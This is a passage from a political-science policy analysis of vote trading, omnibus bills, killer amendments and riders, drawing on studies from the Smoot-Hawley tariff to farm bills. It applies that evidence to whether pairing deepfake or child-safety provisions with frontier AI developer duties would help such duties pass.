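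Setting the order of votes also gives a chair some power. Casella and Macé describe a later experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy in which chairs put the bills they preferred first, where those bills attracted the most favours. But Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, found that members may turn against a chair who manipulates the agenda. The models in the previous section don't account for this resentment. Legislators who feel that a chair used a child-safety bill to force a contested duty on them might likewise vote against a package they would gain from, or retaliate against the chair on a later bill.

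### What additions do to public support

A legislator who expects voters to like a package has a reason to support it, whatever she thinks of its parts. Researchers can measure voters' reactions with a *survey experiment*, which randomly varies the policy each respondent reads about. Climate policy is a useful comparison for frontier duties because it also aims to prevent future damage and a well-funded industry opposes it. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) expect fossil-fuel companies to describe any climate reform as harmful to people on low and middle incomes, and they recommend adding economic and social policies partly to answer that claim.

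In *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested support for 40 climate, social and economic policies among a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. They used two *conjoint experiments*, which show people packages of randomly chosen policies so that researchers can compare support for packages with and without a given policy.

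Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee to a climate package increased support for it, as did adding clean energy standards, which are themselves a climate policy. According to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab, support was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for packages that included a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs than for packages with no economic policy.

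The additions raised support most among people of colour. Stokes and Mildenberger write that combining the policies increased support even among Republicans, which matters for any bill that needs votes from both parties. A package can become more popular overall and also more partisan. If an addition raised support by 20 points among Democrats but not among Republicans, average support would rise, but a Republican legislator would have no more reason to vote for the bill.

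A later study had less encouraging results. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* (2024), researchers there and at two University of Colorado campuses asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies. Some respondents saw a climate policy alone. Others saw it paired with a pause on new environmental regulations, with infrastructure spending, with economic redistribution such as higher taxes on the wealthy, or with a social justice measure such as race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts. The climate policies lost support when paired with a pause on regulations or a social justice measure.

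A pause on regulations would probably appeal to conservatives, and social justice measures to liberals, but an addition that pleases one group can put off another and lose more support than it gains. The additions that worked in the earlier study mostly offered people something concrete, such as a job, a higher wage or a cheaper home. The two studies also used different designs and climate policies, which may also help explain why their results differ.

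On this evidence, a harm provision seems fairly well suited to being packaged with a frontier duty. Protection from sexual deepfakes is a concrete benefit, and it doesn't divide the parties much, judging by the nearly unanimous House vote on the Take It Down Act. However, the climate studies measured how an addition affects support for the policy that advocates wanted to pass. A legislator deciding whether to accept an AI package would also want to know how much support the harm provision loses when it comes with a duty. If voters who like a deepfake ban become suspicious of it once it includes rules for AI developers, the sponsor has weakened the provision the package was built around.

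### What a poll on a combined AI bill can show

Polls on a popular AI bill can't show how pairing its provisions affects support, because there is nothing to compare the results with. Suppose a poll finds 80 percent support for a bill that bans sexual deepfakes and requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. The invented figures below show two very different situations that would produce this result.

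| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake ban alone | 85% | 85% |
| Reporting duty alone | 80% | 55% |
| Both in one bill | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, the pairing doesn't raise support for the duty and lowers support for the ban by 5 points, so the sponsor would do at least as well with voters by proposing two bills. In the second, the package has 25 points more support than the duty alone, so at least a quarter of the public would accept a package containing a duty they don't support by itself. A poll on only the combined bill can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a poll on only the ban. The sponsors' poll on Utah's HB 286, a bill that joined child safety to frontier duties, has the same problem as evidence for pairing.

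To measure the effect, a pollster would have to assign people at random to read about the ban, the duty or the package. Asking everyone about all three is a weaker test, because respondents may try to keep their answers consistent. Another group could read about the ban and the duty as two separate bills introduced together. If this group supported the duty as much as the people who read about the package did, its popularity would come from appearing next to the ban, and the sponsor wouldn't need to join the two in one bill.

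Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would not measure how much people care. Whether a member accepts a package depends on how much she gains from one part and loses from the other, but a yes or no answer about each part shows only whether it is a gain or a loss. A legislator would learn more by asking voters whether they would think worse of her for rejecting the package if she then voted for a separate deepfake ban. If most voters wouldn't mind, a poll showing 80 percent support for the package gives her little reason to accept the duty.

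A survey also shows respondents both parts of the package. Most voters will hear about a real AI package from a headline or an advertisement, which may mention only the deepfake ban. Their support for the bill would then be close to their support for the ban. If opponents of the duty campaigned successfully, voters might instead hear about little except the duty. A survey could measure both effects by giving some respondents a short news story about the bill and others an argument from its opponents.

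### Lobbying and legislators

In vote-trading experiments, the experimenter sets what each participant gains or loses from each outcome before anyone votes, whereas lobbyists try to change what legislators stand to gain or lose. In the earlier example with five legislators, members 3 and 4 dislike the duty but gain 2 each from the package. A developer could defeat the package by persuading just those two that they would lose more than 2 by voting yes, perhaps by threatening to fund their opponents at the next election. Public support for the bill might not change, so a national survey would not detect the shift even with the right questions.

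The laboratory studies also leave out most of what makes a legislator's promise reliable or unreliable. Fischbacher and Schudy gave their students a new committee every round, while legislators deal with the same colleagues for years and can punish someone who breaks a promise. Fischbacher and Schudy expect trust to matter less when there are more decision makers, when stakes are unequal and when members don't know each other's preferences, but more when members can talk. A real legislature has all of these features, so it is hard to guess whether the experiments overstate or understate how much trust matters.

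The small size of the committees may be less of a problem than it seems. Fischbacher and Schudy point out that when members follow the party line, a few parties make the decision, so a committee of three could represent three parties. But a party leader also has to keep her own members united and may want the other side to fail, whereas the students only had to consider their own points.

Survey respondents also face no consequences for their answers, whereas a legislator has to defend a recorded vote to constituents, donors and party leaders, who may all want different things. Surveys are therefore better evidence of the pressure she faces from voters than of how she will vote. They are most useful when a duty lacks public support and might gain it by being paired with a popular provision. If a duty is already popular but fails because developers lobby against it, adding a deepfake ban will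 do little for its popularity. The ban would have to help by making a no vote harder for a legislator to explain, and researchers need evidence from actual votes to test that.

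## Roll-call studies of vote trading

A roll-call record doesn't show why members voted as they did. If a senator from a state with no sugar growers votes for a sugar tariff, she may be returning a favour to a colleague, or she may support tariffs in general. Researchers therefore estimate how each member would have voted without a trade, usually from the local economy, the member's party and her other votes. They then look for votes that differ from the estimate in ways trading would explain.

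### Stratmann's test

Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, developed a test of this kind and applied it to votes on farm policy. Suppose that senators from sugar and lumber states have agreed to support each other's tariffs. The researcher first predicts each senator's vote on the lumber tariff from the size of the state's lumber industry and the senator's politics. She then adds that prediction to an equation for the sugar vote:

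support for sugar tariff = *a* + *b* × (sugar interests) + *c* × (party or ideology) + *d* × (predicted support for lumber tariff)

If *d* is positive, senators with local reasons to want a lumber tariff were more likely to support the sugar tariff than expected from their states' sugar interests and their own politics. As an invented example, if 30 percent of senators from states with neither industry voted for the sugar tariff and 55 percent of otherwise similar senators from lumber states did, trading might account for the 25-point difference.

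The equation uses predicted lumber votes because actual ones would be misleading. A senator who likes tariffs in general will vote for both the lumber and sugar tariffs without any deal, and no measure of ideology fully captures that leaning. Predicted votes remove much of this problem, but *d* would still be positive, even with no vote trading, if lumber states had an unmeasured reason to want a sugar tariff.

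Stratmann found trading coalitions on some votes but not others. In a later article, *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (1995), he examined a broader range of votes on subsidies for farmers, cities and organised labour. He concluded that trading was widespread, that it changed the votes of many Democrats, and that the Democratic party helped its members arrange the deals.

### The Smoot-Hawley tariff

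The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 was the last act in which Congress set import duties for every kind of good. *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (Irwin, 2017) describes how the Senate voted on some of the same duties twice within a few months. Between October 1929 and February 1930, Democrats and rebel Republicans from farm states cut many of the bill's industrial duties. They could do so because the Senate was sitting as a "committee of the whole", in which any senator could propose amendments.

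In early March the bill moved to the Senate proper, where senators could reopen any of these decisions. On 5 March they raised the sugar duty, less than two months after voting to return it to its 1922 level. They also reversed earlier votes on cement and lumber. Reed Smoot, the Finance Committee chairman, represented Utah's sugar beet growers. Critics accused him of organising a trade of votes among senators who wanted protection for sugar, lumber, oil, cement and glass. David Walsh, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate that people had privately admitted to exchanging votes.

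Irwin and Kroszner (1996), in *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, tested the accusation using Senate votes on those five goods. Local producers significantly influenced the votes on four of them. The exception was cement, which Irwin and Kroszner dropped from the analysis. Using Stratmann's test, they also found trading coalitions among senators whose states had otherwise unrelated interests.

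Dye and Sicotte (2005), in *The Institutional Determinants of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, repeated the test with more votes. They combined the multiple votes on each good and looked for trading only after 4 March, when the alleged deal began. Votes on sugar, lumber, oil and glass were each linked to votes on at least one of the others in the way a trade would produce. Cement again failed the test. Dye and Sicotte suggest that only one or two senators from cement states may have joined the deal, which a test based on whole industries could easily miss.

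For four of the five goods, a model that included local industries and vote trading explained more than twice as much of the variation in votes as one based on ideology alone. For the fifth, it explained almost twice as much. The improvement reflects local interests and trading together, so it doesn't show how many votes the trades changed.

The repeated votes make this unusually good evidence, because a state's industries barely change in two months. But the economy was getting worse, which may have made some senators more protectionist, and Republican leaders may have put more pressure on their own members. Dye and Sicotte found that Democrats' opposition to higher duties weakened after 4 March on most of the goods, which suggests that leaders also made deals across party lines. All these tests cover only goods that senators had already named in accusations of trading, so they can't show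 how common trading was across the rest of the bill.

Two earlier studies of the tariff found that party explained the votes and local interests added little. One used only House votes on the whole bill. Irwin and Kroszner argued that such votes hide the influence of special interests, because a member has to weigh hundreds of duties at once. The other study also covered eleven Senate amendments and still found little sign of local interests, so the choice of votes doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

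The March trades also affected the final law less than their notoriety suggests. A conference committee, which negotiates a common text between the two chambers, did more than the trades to restore the industrial duties. The Senate accepted the committee's version by 44 votes to 42. According to Irwin, the five Democrats who voted for it were decisive, and duties on goods such as Louisiana sugar and Florida fruit had won them over.

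The final vote on an AI package also tells us little about support for its parts. A large majority for a bill that combines a deepfake ban with a duty on frontier AI developers could mean that members like both, or that they dislike the duty but want the ban. A recorded vote on a motion to strike the duty would be much better evidence. If the motion failed, a researcher could check whether members who opposed the duty for local or ideological reasons had voted to keep it, and what they got in return.

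### Food stamps and farm subsidies

The alliance between supporters of food stamps and farm subsidies is probably the best-known vote trade in Congress. *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* (Ferejohn 1986) examines the usual account, in which members from farm districts were finding it harder to pass their crop programs and saw food stamps as a way to win urban votes. Urban members, who were struggling to get welfare programs through a Congress with conservative leaders, agreed to support farm bills in return. Ferejohn found plenty of anecdotal evidence for this account, and members of all kinds seemed to agree that there had been deals.

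Supporters of food stamps and supporters of farm subsidies at first traded votes on separate bills. In 1964 the House passed a food stamp bill and a wheat and cotton bill on the same day. In 1973 Congress put food stamps into the farm bill, which it has usually renewed about every five years. With both programs in one bill, neither side could get the other's votes and then go back on the deal.

Roll-call evidence supports the view that the alliance existed but suggests that it was uneven. *Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House*, which covers votes from 1985 and 1986, finds an active coalition of members representing tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and the poor. Members representing wheat, rice and cotton farmers participated much less, and those representing feed-grain growers did not participate. The farm bill therefore benefited some groups whose representatives did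 little to support the others.

In 2013 House Republicans tried to break up the package.

| House vote | Contents | Cut to food stamps over ten years | Result | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Farm programs and food stamps | About $20 billion | Failed, 195 to 234 | 24 |
| July 2013 | Farm programs only | None | Passed, 216 to 208 | 0 |
| September 2013 | Food stamps only | About $39 billion | Passed, 217 to 210 | 0 |
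| January 2014 | Farm programs and food stamps | About $8 billion | Passed, 251 to 166 | 89 |

Most Democrats opposed the June bill because they thought it cut food stamps too deeply, while many of the 62 Republicans who opposed it thought it still spent too much. Once Republican leaders had separated the two parts, they could pass each without Democrats, and they nearly doubled the cut to food stamps. But Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House, so neither House bill could become law as it stood. The final law rejoined the two parts, with a much smaller cut. Only 162 House Republicans voted for it, well short of a majority of the chamber.

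Similarly, in 2018 House Republicans narrowly passed a farm bill that included stricter work requirements for food stamps, without any Democratic votes. The Senate's version and the final law both left those requirements out, and the House passed the final version 369 to 47.

The alliance failed to protect food stamps in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. They passed a law that raised crop subsidies and cut food stamps by about $187 billion over ten years. They used a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, and no Democrat voted for the law. In November 2025, Congress extended much of what remained of the 2018 farm law until September 2026.

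The farm bill shows that a vote trade can last for decades, but it protects the weaker partner only while the stronger one needs its votes. Farm-state Republicans could help cut food stamps in 2025 because they no longer needed urban Democrats to pass crop subsidies. A frontier duty would start in a similarly weak position, because a popular harm provision could pass without the votes of the duty's backers, leaving them little leverage when someone proposed to weaken the duty.

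### Local projects and old school friends

Leaders can also win votes with *pork-barrel projects*, such as a new road or bridge in a member's district. In *Greasing the Wheels*, Evans (2004) studied how leaders in Congress use these projects to build majorities for bills that serve a more general purpose. One of the cases was the House Public Works and Transportation Committee, which gave members projects in their districts to gain their support for its legislation.

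The effect of a project on a vote is hard to measure because leaders choose which members get projects. If they give projects mainly to members whose support is uncertain, recipients may support the bill no more often than other members do, even if the projects changed many votes. If they use projects to reward loyal members, recipients will support the bill more often even if the projects changed nothing. A researcher has to account for how each member would probably have voted without a project, as in Stratmann's test.

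A local project has two advantages over a deepfake ban for winning votes for a frontier duty. Leaders can give it only to the members whose votes they need, and withhold it from anyone who refuses. A deepfake ban benefits every district, including those of members who vote against the package. In the earlier example with five legislators, the duty needed the vote of only one of its three opponents. A state research centre in member 3's district might secure that vote with a smaller concession than a deepfake ban.

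Personal relationships can also make trades easier. In *Friends in High Places*, Cohen and Malloy (2014) estimated that senators' school and university alumni networks affected their votes nearly 60 percent as much as state-level considerations did, after controlling for characteristics that network members share. They concluded that senators used these ties to trade votes, and that the networks also helped them obtain money for local projects. A friend can change a senator's vote through persuasion as well as by promising a favour, so the 60 percent figure may reflect more than trading.

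Guerrero and Matter looked for trading on a much larger scale in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016). They used more than nine million individual votes from 40 years of Congress to map a network of likely traders. They found more trading in the Senate than in the House, and less in recent congresses, when the parties were highly polarised.

Members who rarely cross party lines have fewer partners to trade with. But some of the decline could come from leaders putting more deals into large packages, where a trade is harder to detect because there is only one vote instead of two to compare. Either way, a sponsor who wants votes for a duty on frontier AI developers today probably has to bargain more with party leaders than with individual members of the other party.

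### How often additions kill bills

Adding a contested duty to a popular bill might instead defeat the whole bill. Suppose three legislators rank a deepfake ban, the same ban with a duty on frontier developers, and no law. Member 3 prefers no law, but if a ban passes, he wants it to include the duty.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ban alone | No law | Ban with duty |
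| Member 2 | Ban with duty | Ban alone | No law |
| Member 3 | No law | Ban with duty | Ban alone |

The ban alone would pass with the votes of members 1 and 2. But member 3 proposes adding the duty, and the amendment passes because member 2, whose first choice is to have both, votes for it. Members 1 and 3 then defeat the amended bill, which leaves member 2 with neither provision, her last choice.

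She could have prevented this by voting against the amendment, after which the ban alone would have passed. Political scientists call this kind of looking ahead *sophisticated voting*. A killer amendment can therefore work only if some supporters of the bill don't see what will happen or think voting against the addition is too politically risky. Leaders can also refuse to let anyone propose such an amendment.

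Successful killer amendments seem to be rare. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from 1993 to 1996 and couldn't attribute the defeat of any bill to one of them.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 for killer amendments, which cause a bill to fail when it would otherwise have passed. The House defeated only 134 measures on a recorded final vote in that period, and had added an amendment by recorded vote to 26 of them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for signs that an amendment had introduced a new issue and changed who supported the bill. An amendment that only made a bill stronger or weaker on the original issue would leave members on roughly the same sides. This test and a review of each debate left at most five likely killer amendments.

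The clearest example is the Powell amendment of 1956. The House was considering federal money for building schools, and Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed denying it to states that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. The amendment passed 225 to 192, and the amended bill then failed 194 to 224. Some scholars doubt that the original bill had enough support from southern Democrats to pass. But party leaders' private vote counts, published in 2003, suggest that it would have passed easily.

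In 1974 two amendments on sugar workers' pay may have done the same to a bill renewing sugar subsidies. The chairman of the Agriculture Committee warned members not to turn a sugar program into a social welfare program. They added the amendments anyway, a number of Republicans refused to support the amended bill, and it failed 175 to 209. Food stamps were helping to pass farm bills in the same period, so a social measure that benefits the poor can either attract votes to a farm bill or drive them away.

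Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, asked why any killer amendments succeed when sophisticated voting should defeat them. They found two more successful cases from the years after the Civil War, and noted that every successful killer amendment then known concerned race. Voters cared strongly about the subject and understood it easily. To save the school funding, a northern member would have had to vote against Powell's amendment and then explain to constituents why he had apparently voted for segregation.

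Few voters follow frontier AI policy closely. A legislator who supports incident reporting can vote to drop it from a child-safety bill and explain that she did so to save the bill, although she may have to answer to advocacy groups. A frontier AI duty therefore makes a poor killer amendment, because its supporters can abandon it with little political risk. A sponsor who attaches such a duty to a popular bill is also more likely to lose the duty than the bill, at least where members can vote on the two separately.

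Child safety is closer to the kind of issue that makes killer amendments work. An opponent of a frontier bill could propose adding a sweeping ban on chatbots for minors, which members would find hard to vote against. The ban would defeat the bill if it turned chatbot companies and their allies in the legislature against the whole package. A sponsor who wants to combine frontier and child-safety provisions therefore has reason to settle the child-safety wording before the bill reaches the floor.

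These studies probably understate the danger, because they count only amendments that reached a recorded vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that leaders who expect a killer amendment may never schedule the bill, or may make concessions to the person threatening to propose it. Defeats on the House floor averaged fewer than three a year in their data, so a bill in trouble usually fails somewhere else. A bill that passes and is then vetoed, as California's SB 1047 was, wouldn't appear among the 134 defeats.

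The studies also cover amendments to bills in Congress, whereas a state committee can write the duty into an AI bill from the start. If members can't remove the duty on the floor, its supporters can't vote it down to save the rest of the bill. They would have to find out before the bill left committee whether it could pass with the duty in it. The rarity of killer amendments in Congress should therefore only weakly reassure a sponsor who brings a finished package to the floor in the last days of a session.

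## Studies that trace which bills get attached to larger ones

Most provisions that leaders attach to a larger bill never get a recorded vote of their own, so researchers can learn little from roll calls about how these provisions were added. They can instead start with the finished law and trace its contents back to the original bills by reading legislative histories or using software to match the text.

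### How Krutz found omnibus bills and their attachments

Krutz read the histories of bills, starting with 1,180 major ones from 1949 to 1994. Most were among the 10 percent of bills that received the most coverage in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of what Congress did. He classified 242 of the 1,180 as omnibus bills based on their breadth and length, and more than 98 percent of those 242 became law.

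Krutz found that omnibus bills became more common gradually from 1950 onwards, with new peaks in the 1980s. Other scholars had dated their rise to 1980 or 1981, when the annual budget bill became enormous. Omnibus bills took up about 15 percent of the *Almanac*'s coverage of major bills from 1949 to 1980 and 39 percent from 1981 to 1994. Long bills take more space to describe, so coverage may exaggerate their importance. In a simple count, omnibus bills made up between 15 and 30 percent of major bills in the later decades.

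Krutz examined 3,190 bills that Congress had seriously considered between 1979 and 1994 and found that leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16 percent, to omnibus bills. Of the attached bills, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest. The 16 percent may be a little high because Krutz added some attached bills that had no *Almanac* article of their own after finding them in articles about the omnibus bills. Similar bills that were never attached would have been left out of his sample.

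Health supplied the most attachments, with 66, followed by defence with 54. Only 14 came from space, science and technology. Krutz attributes the health figure mainly to the 22 committees with a claim on the subject, any of which could hold up a separate bill.

An airport development program expired in 1980, and several attempts to revive it failed, partly because members disagreed about its direction and partly because five House committees and four Senate committees had a say. In 1982 Senate leaders attached it to a popular tax bill. The chairman of the House aviation subcommittee said afterwards that a separate bill would have attracted contentious amendments. The program needed both protection from its opponents and a way around the nine committees, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

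### Which bills leaders attach

To separate such influences, Krutz used a logit model, which estimates how each feature of a bill changes its odds of attachment while holding the others constant:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance that leaders attach the bill, each *x* is a feature of the bill or the period, and each *b* is that feature's coefficient. The last column below applies his coefficients to a bill that would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of being attached.

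| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| President opposes the bill | 2.094 | 8.1 | 47% |
| Regular spending bill | 2.079 | 8.0 | 47% |
| Opposition in Congress | 1.374 | 4.0 | 31% |
| On the majority party's agenda | 1.253 | 3.5 | 28% |
| On the president's agenda | 1.065 | 2.9 | 24% |
| Pays for local projects | 1.000 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Sponsor in the majority party | 0.785 | 2.2 | 20% |
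| Divided government | 0.684 | 2.0 | 18% |

Krutz describes bills that the president opposed as 39 percent more likely to be attached to a larger bill. That figure is an increase of 39 percentage points for a bill that would otherwise have had an even chance of attachment. The model's effects are largest for such bills, but few bills start with an even chance.

Bills in subjects split among many committees were also more likely to be attached to larger ones. For a bill with an even chance of being attached, one standard deviation more fragmentation among committees raised that chance to 86 percent. A similar increase in the budget deficit raised it only to 63 percent, although deficits were the usual explanation for omnibus bills at the time. AI touches commerce, the courts, defence and education, so a federal AI bill may face the same trouble with committees as health bills did.

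Prominence, measured by *Almanac* coverage, has the largest effect in the model, and it makes attachment less likely. If a bill would otherwise have an even chance of being attached, being one standard deviation more prominent than average lowers that chance to about 6 percent. Krutz argues that members and presidents want to consider big changes separately and would punish leaders who kept putting them in packages. He concludes that omnibus bills are most useful for mid-sized policy changes. A duty on frontier AI developers may therefore be harder to attach if it has already made headlines.

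In a second version of the model, Krutz tested combinations of features. Items on the majority party's agenda that the president opposed were more likely to be in packages than the two features would predict separately. The same was true of local projects whose sponsors belonged to the majority.

The first version of the model was right 89 percent of the time, only modestly better than the 84 percent someone would get by guessing that leaders attached none of the bills. Krutz also used the same articles to judge whether a bill faced opposition and whether leaders had attached it. A reporter explaining why a bill ended up in a package may dwell on the opposition to it, while an article on a bill that quietly died may not mention any. That would make opposition look more important than it was.

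### Do attachments escape notice?

To explain why packages work, Krutz draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that the outcome of a political fight depends on how many people join it. Leaders keep that number small by putting a contested measure in an omnibus bill, because busy members and reporters concentrate on the bill's nucleus. Senator Robert Byrd said that only God knew what was in the 1998 spending package.

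Krutz has good anecdotes about bills escaping notice inside larger ones, but he didn't measure attention directly. His closest evidence is that prominent bills were attached less often, since a well-known bill is harder to hide. But a prominent bill is also more likely to get its own floor time, so leaders would have less need to attach it even if every member read every page.

The argument also applies better to some opponents than to others. A legislator may overlook a clause on incident reporting on page 600, but the AI companies it covers employ people to find it. Attaching a bill to a larger one can stop a dispute from spreading to the public and to members with no stake in it. That may not help a duty on frontier AI developers, because the companies are well placed to win a small dispute that only they follow closely.

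### Matching the text of bills

Text matching finds attachments that no reporter mentioned. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) developed a method similar to plagiarism detection and applied it to the Affordable Care Act. The bill that became the act began as a seven-page proposal on mortgage help for military personnel and ended at about 900 pages. The researchers compared each section of the final law with each section of every unenacted bill from that Congress and found hundreds of matches.

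Casas Salleras and colleagues used text matching to search two decades of legislation for whole bills that had become law inside others. They wrote in their LegBranch summary that members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and only about 300 become law. Majority members and committee leaders tend to reserve those places for their own bills. Other members look for a bill to attach theirs to, often one that a leader sponsors or that Congress has to pass.

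Senators have an additional reason to attach their bills to others. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so in practice a Senate bill that affects revenue can become law only as part of a House bill. More Senate bills become law as part of House bills than on their own. Even a Senate tax bill that everyone supported would have to be attached to a House bill, so many of these attachments have nothing to do with controversy.

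Casas Salleras and colleagues found that twice as many members had at least one legislative success when hitchhikers, bills enacted as part of larger ones, were counted. The additional members were more often from the minority party or outside the leadership. Eatough and Preece similarly found that the usual counts of bills passed overlook successes by women and Black members of the House.

These counts can be too low or too high. Casas Salleras and colleagues left out partial bills and bills from earlier Congresses, which makes hitchhiking look rarer than it is. But several bills can contain the same proposal, so the number of hitchhiker bills may be well above the number of policies enacted this way. Reynolds and Hanson, for example, matched 374 bills to only 235 additions in the spending packages they studied.

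Matching text also can't show why a proposal had to be attached to a larger bill, or whether its sponsor persuaded anyone. No single account of how members assemble laws fits them all. In Jeremy Gelman's study of seven landmark laws, summarised by Lewis (2025) in *Governments Are Instituted*, the method varied dramatically even among similar kinds of bill.

Casas Salleras and colleagues think members probably judge hitchhiker bills more on their merits than on partisan advantage, because these bills attract less notice. Krutz thought low visibility helped contested measures avoid a fight. Both could be true of different bills, which raises the question of what kind of bill is usually attached.

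### Contested measures and agreed ones

Reynolds and Hanson's interviews seem to contradict Krutz, who found that opposition to a bill made it more likely to be attached to a larger one. Congressional staff told Reynolds and Hanson that leaders want additions that gain votes and seldom accept one that the responsible committee hasn't cleared.

Part of the answer is that a bill can face opposition and still have a large majority. Committees used to pass small public land bills easily. These bills solve local problems, and one aide gave the example of Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. By 2019, a handful of senators had begun to filibuster public land bills, and the committees had started bundling them and looking for a larger bill to attach them to. A bill that only a few senators were blocking could count as opposed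 in Krutz's data, while Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees saw it as an agreed measure that could pass only as part of a larger bill.

Krutz also estimated the chance that a given bill gets attached to a larger one, while Reynolds and Hanson described the bills that had already been attached. The invented figures below fit both accounts.

| | Widely supported bills | Contested bills |
|---|---|---|
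| Sponsors looking for a vehicle | 900 | 100 |
| Bills attached | 90 | 30 |
| Chance of attachment | 10% | 30% |
| Share of all attachments | 75% | 25% |

Contested bills are three times as likely to be attached, but three-quarters of attached bills are uncontroversial because there are far more uncontroversial bills to begin with. Krutz found that majority-party bills had better odds of attachment than minority bills, while Reynolds and Hanson found that in four of the five Congresses they studied, the majority sponsored a smaller share of additions than of all public laws. These findings are also compatible, because the majority can have an advantage in attaching bills and a larger one in passing them alone.

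The packages also differed. Reynolds and Hanson studied spending bills from 2007 to 2016, which usually needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from both parties. Krutz's omnibus bills included budget reconciliation bills, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. In his dissertation, *Taming the Senate* (2010), Hanson argues that divided majority parties mostly use omnibus spending bills to get a budget passed, while united ones also use them to pursue partisan policy.

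Even in Reynolds and Hanson's packages, the added bills were slightly more partisan than other laws. They scored each bill from 0, if all its co-sponsors came from one party, to 1, if the parties supplied equal numbers. The added bills averaged 0.32, compared with 0.38 for public laws in general. A bill would score 0.32 if one party supplied 16 percent of its co-sponsors.

Partisan items get into larger bills because each side accepts the other's demands in exchange for its own. A House committee aide called these items the "tent poles" of the deal. Negotiators settle them first and then add smaller items, many of them bipartisan.

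On this evidence, most attachments are measures that legislators already agree on but that lack floor time. A contested measure is usually attached because a negotiator whose consent is needed to pass the package demanded it, or because a united majority doesn't need anyone else's consent. The backers of a frontier AI duty would therefore need such a negotiator to make it a condition of the deal and give up something else for it. If the duty is only one of many requests, the responsible committee can drop it without explanation.

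### Riders, veto threats and limits on agencies

Reynolds and Hanson left out policy riders, although they describe riders as important for both policy and bargaining. This omission probably makes the packages they studied look less contentious than they were. Staff told them that committees passed the most difficult riders up to party leaders, along with disputes over total spending.

A *limitation rider* in a spending bill forbids an agency to spend money on a particular activity, such as writing or enforcing a rule. Like many riders in spending bills, it doesn't create a program or duty. *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald 2010) examined these riders as a means of control. Congress can use one to stop an agency from acting on a law without repealing it. If a federal agency received reports of AI incidents, for example, a one-sentence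 rider could bar it from spending money to investigate them, although Congress would normally have to renew the rider every year.

This makes attachment useful to opponents of frontier duties as well as supporters. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to use larger bills to limit state AI laws. Opponents may have the easier task, since they need only one sentence to block enforcement, while a working reporting system requires staff, money and detailed rules.

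Presidents who dislike an addition can threaten to veto the whole bill. Ronald Reagan threatened to veto several bills on child vaccination and Medicare, but congressional leaders got them past him by packaging them with programs he supported, as they did with the Small Business Administration's renewal. A threat against a spending bill is harder to believe than one against a separate bill, because a veto could shut down much of the government. But congressional leaders also risk blame for a shutdown, so they may drop a rider that matters less to them than to the president.

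Hassell and Kernell (2016) studied this contest between presidents and leaders in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*. Any study that starts from enacted laws, as Krutz's and the text-matching studies mostly do, is likely to underestimate the effect of veto threats, because a rider that leaders removed after a threat doesn't appear in the final text. Krutz found that presidential opposition multiplied the odds of attachment by eight, which shows that leaders often used packages to get past a president, but not how many other attempts a threat defeated.

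The same applies to a governor facing a combined AI bill. If she signs a package that includes a duty on frontier AI developers, she may have accepted the duty to get the child-safety provisions, or she may have already had it weakened by privately threatening a veto. A researcher would need the earlier drafts to tell which happened.

### What a 98 percent success rate leaves out

In Krutz's data, 98 percent of attached bills became law, compared with 28 percent of the others, but this gap does not measure how much attachment improves a bill's chances. An attached bill becomes law if its package does, and leaders rarely bring up a package that they expect to fail. They also remove additions that threaten the final vote, and those bills then count as unattached.

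In the invented example above, suppose that all 120 attached bills become law. Attached contested bills then have a 100 percent success rate, but the sponsor of a contested bill who is deciding whether to look for a vehicle has only a 30 percent chance of finding one. Some of the attached bills would have passed anyway. If 60 of the 90 widely supported ones could have become law alone, only the other 30 needed to be attached.

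Attaching a bill may also weaken the rest of the package. A leader who spends weeks negotiating over one contested clause has less time for the others and may have to give the other party something in return. Neither Krutz's model nor text matching can measure what a sponsor or leader gave up.

Bills that nearly made it into a package would provide better evidence. A researcher could collect requests for inclusion from committee files and compare the bills that were included with similar ones left out for an unrelated reason, such as being meant for a different package that collapsed in the last week of the session. Reynolds and Hanson warn that the bills introduced in a session are a poor substitute for such requests, because most were never serious contenders. Likewise, a sponsor would learn little from counting the AI duties that became law in packages without also counting those that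 leaders refused or removed.

### Unread text and blurred responsibility

Krutz takes seriously the objection that packages are undemocratic. Committees often hold fewer hearings on them, and members on the floor must accept or reject the whole package. A member can later defend the vote by citing a part constituents like, and a challenger can attack it by citing another, so voters have trouble telling where their representative stands on any part.

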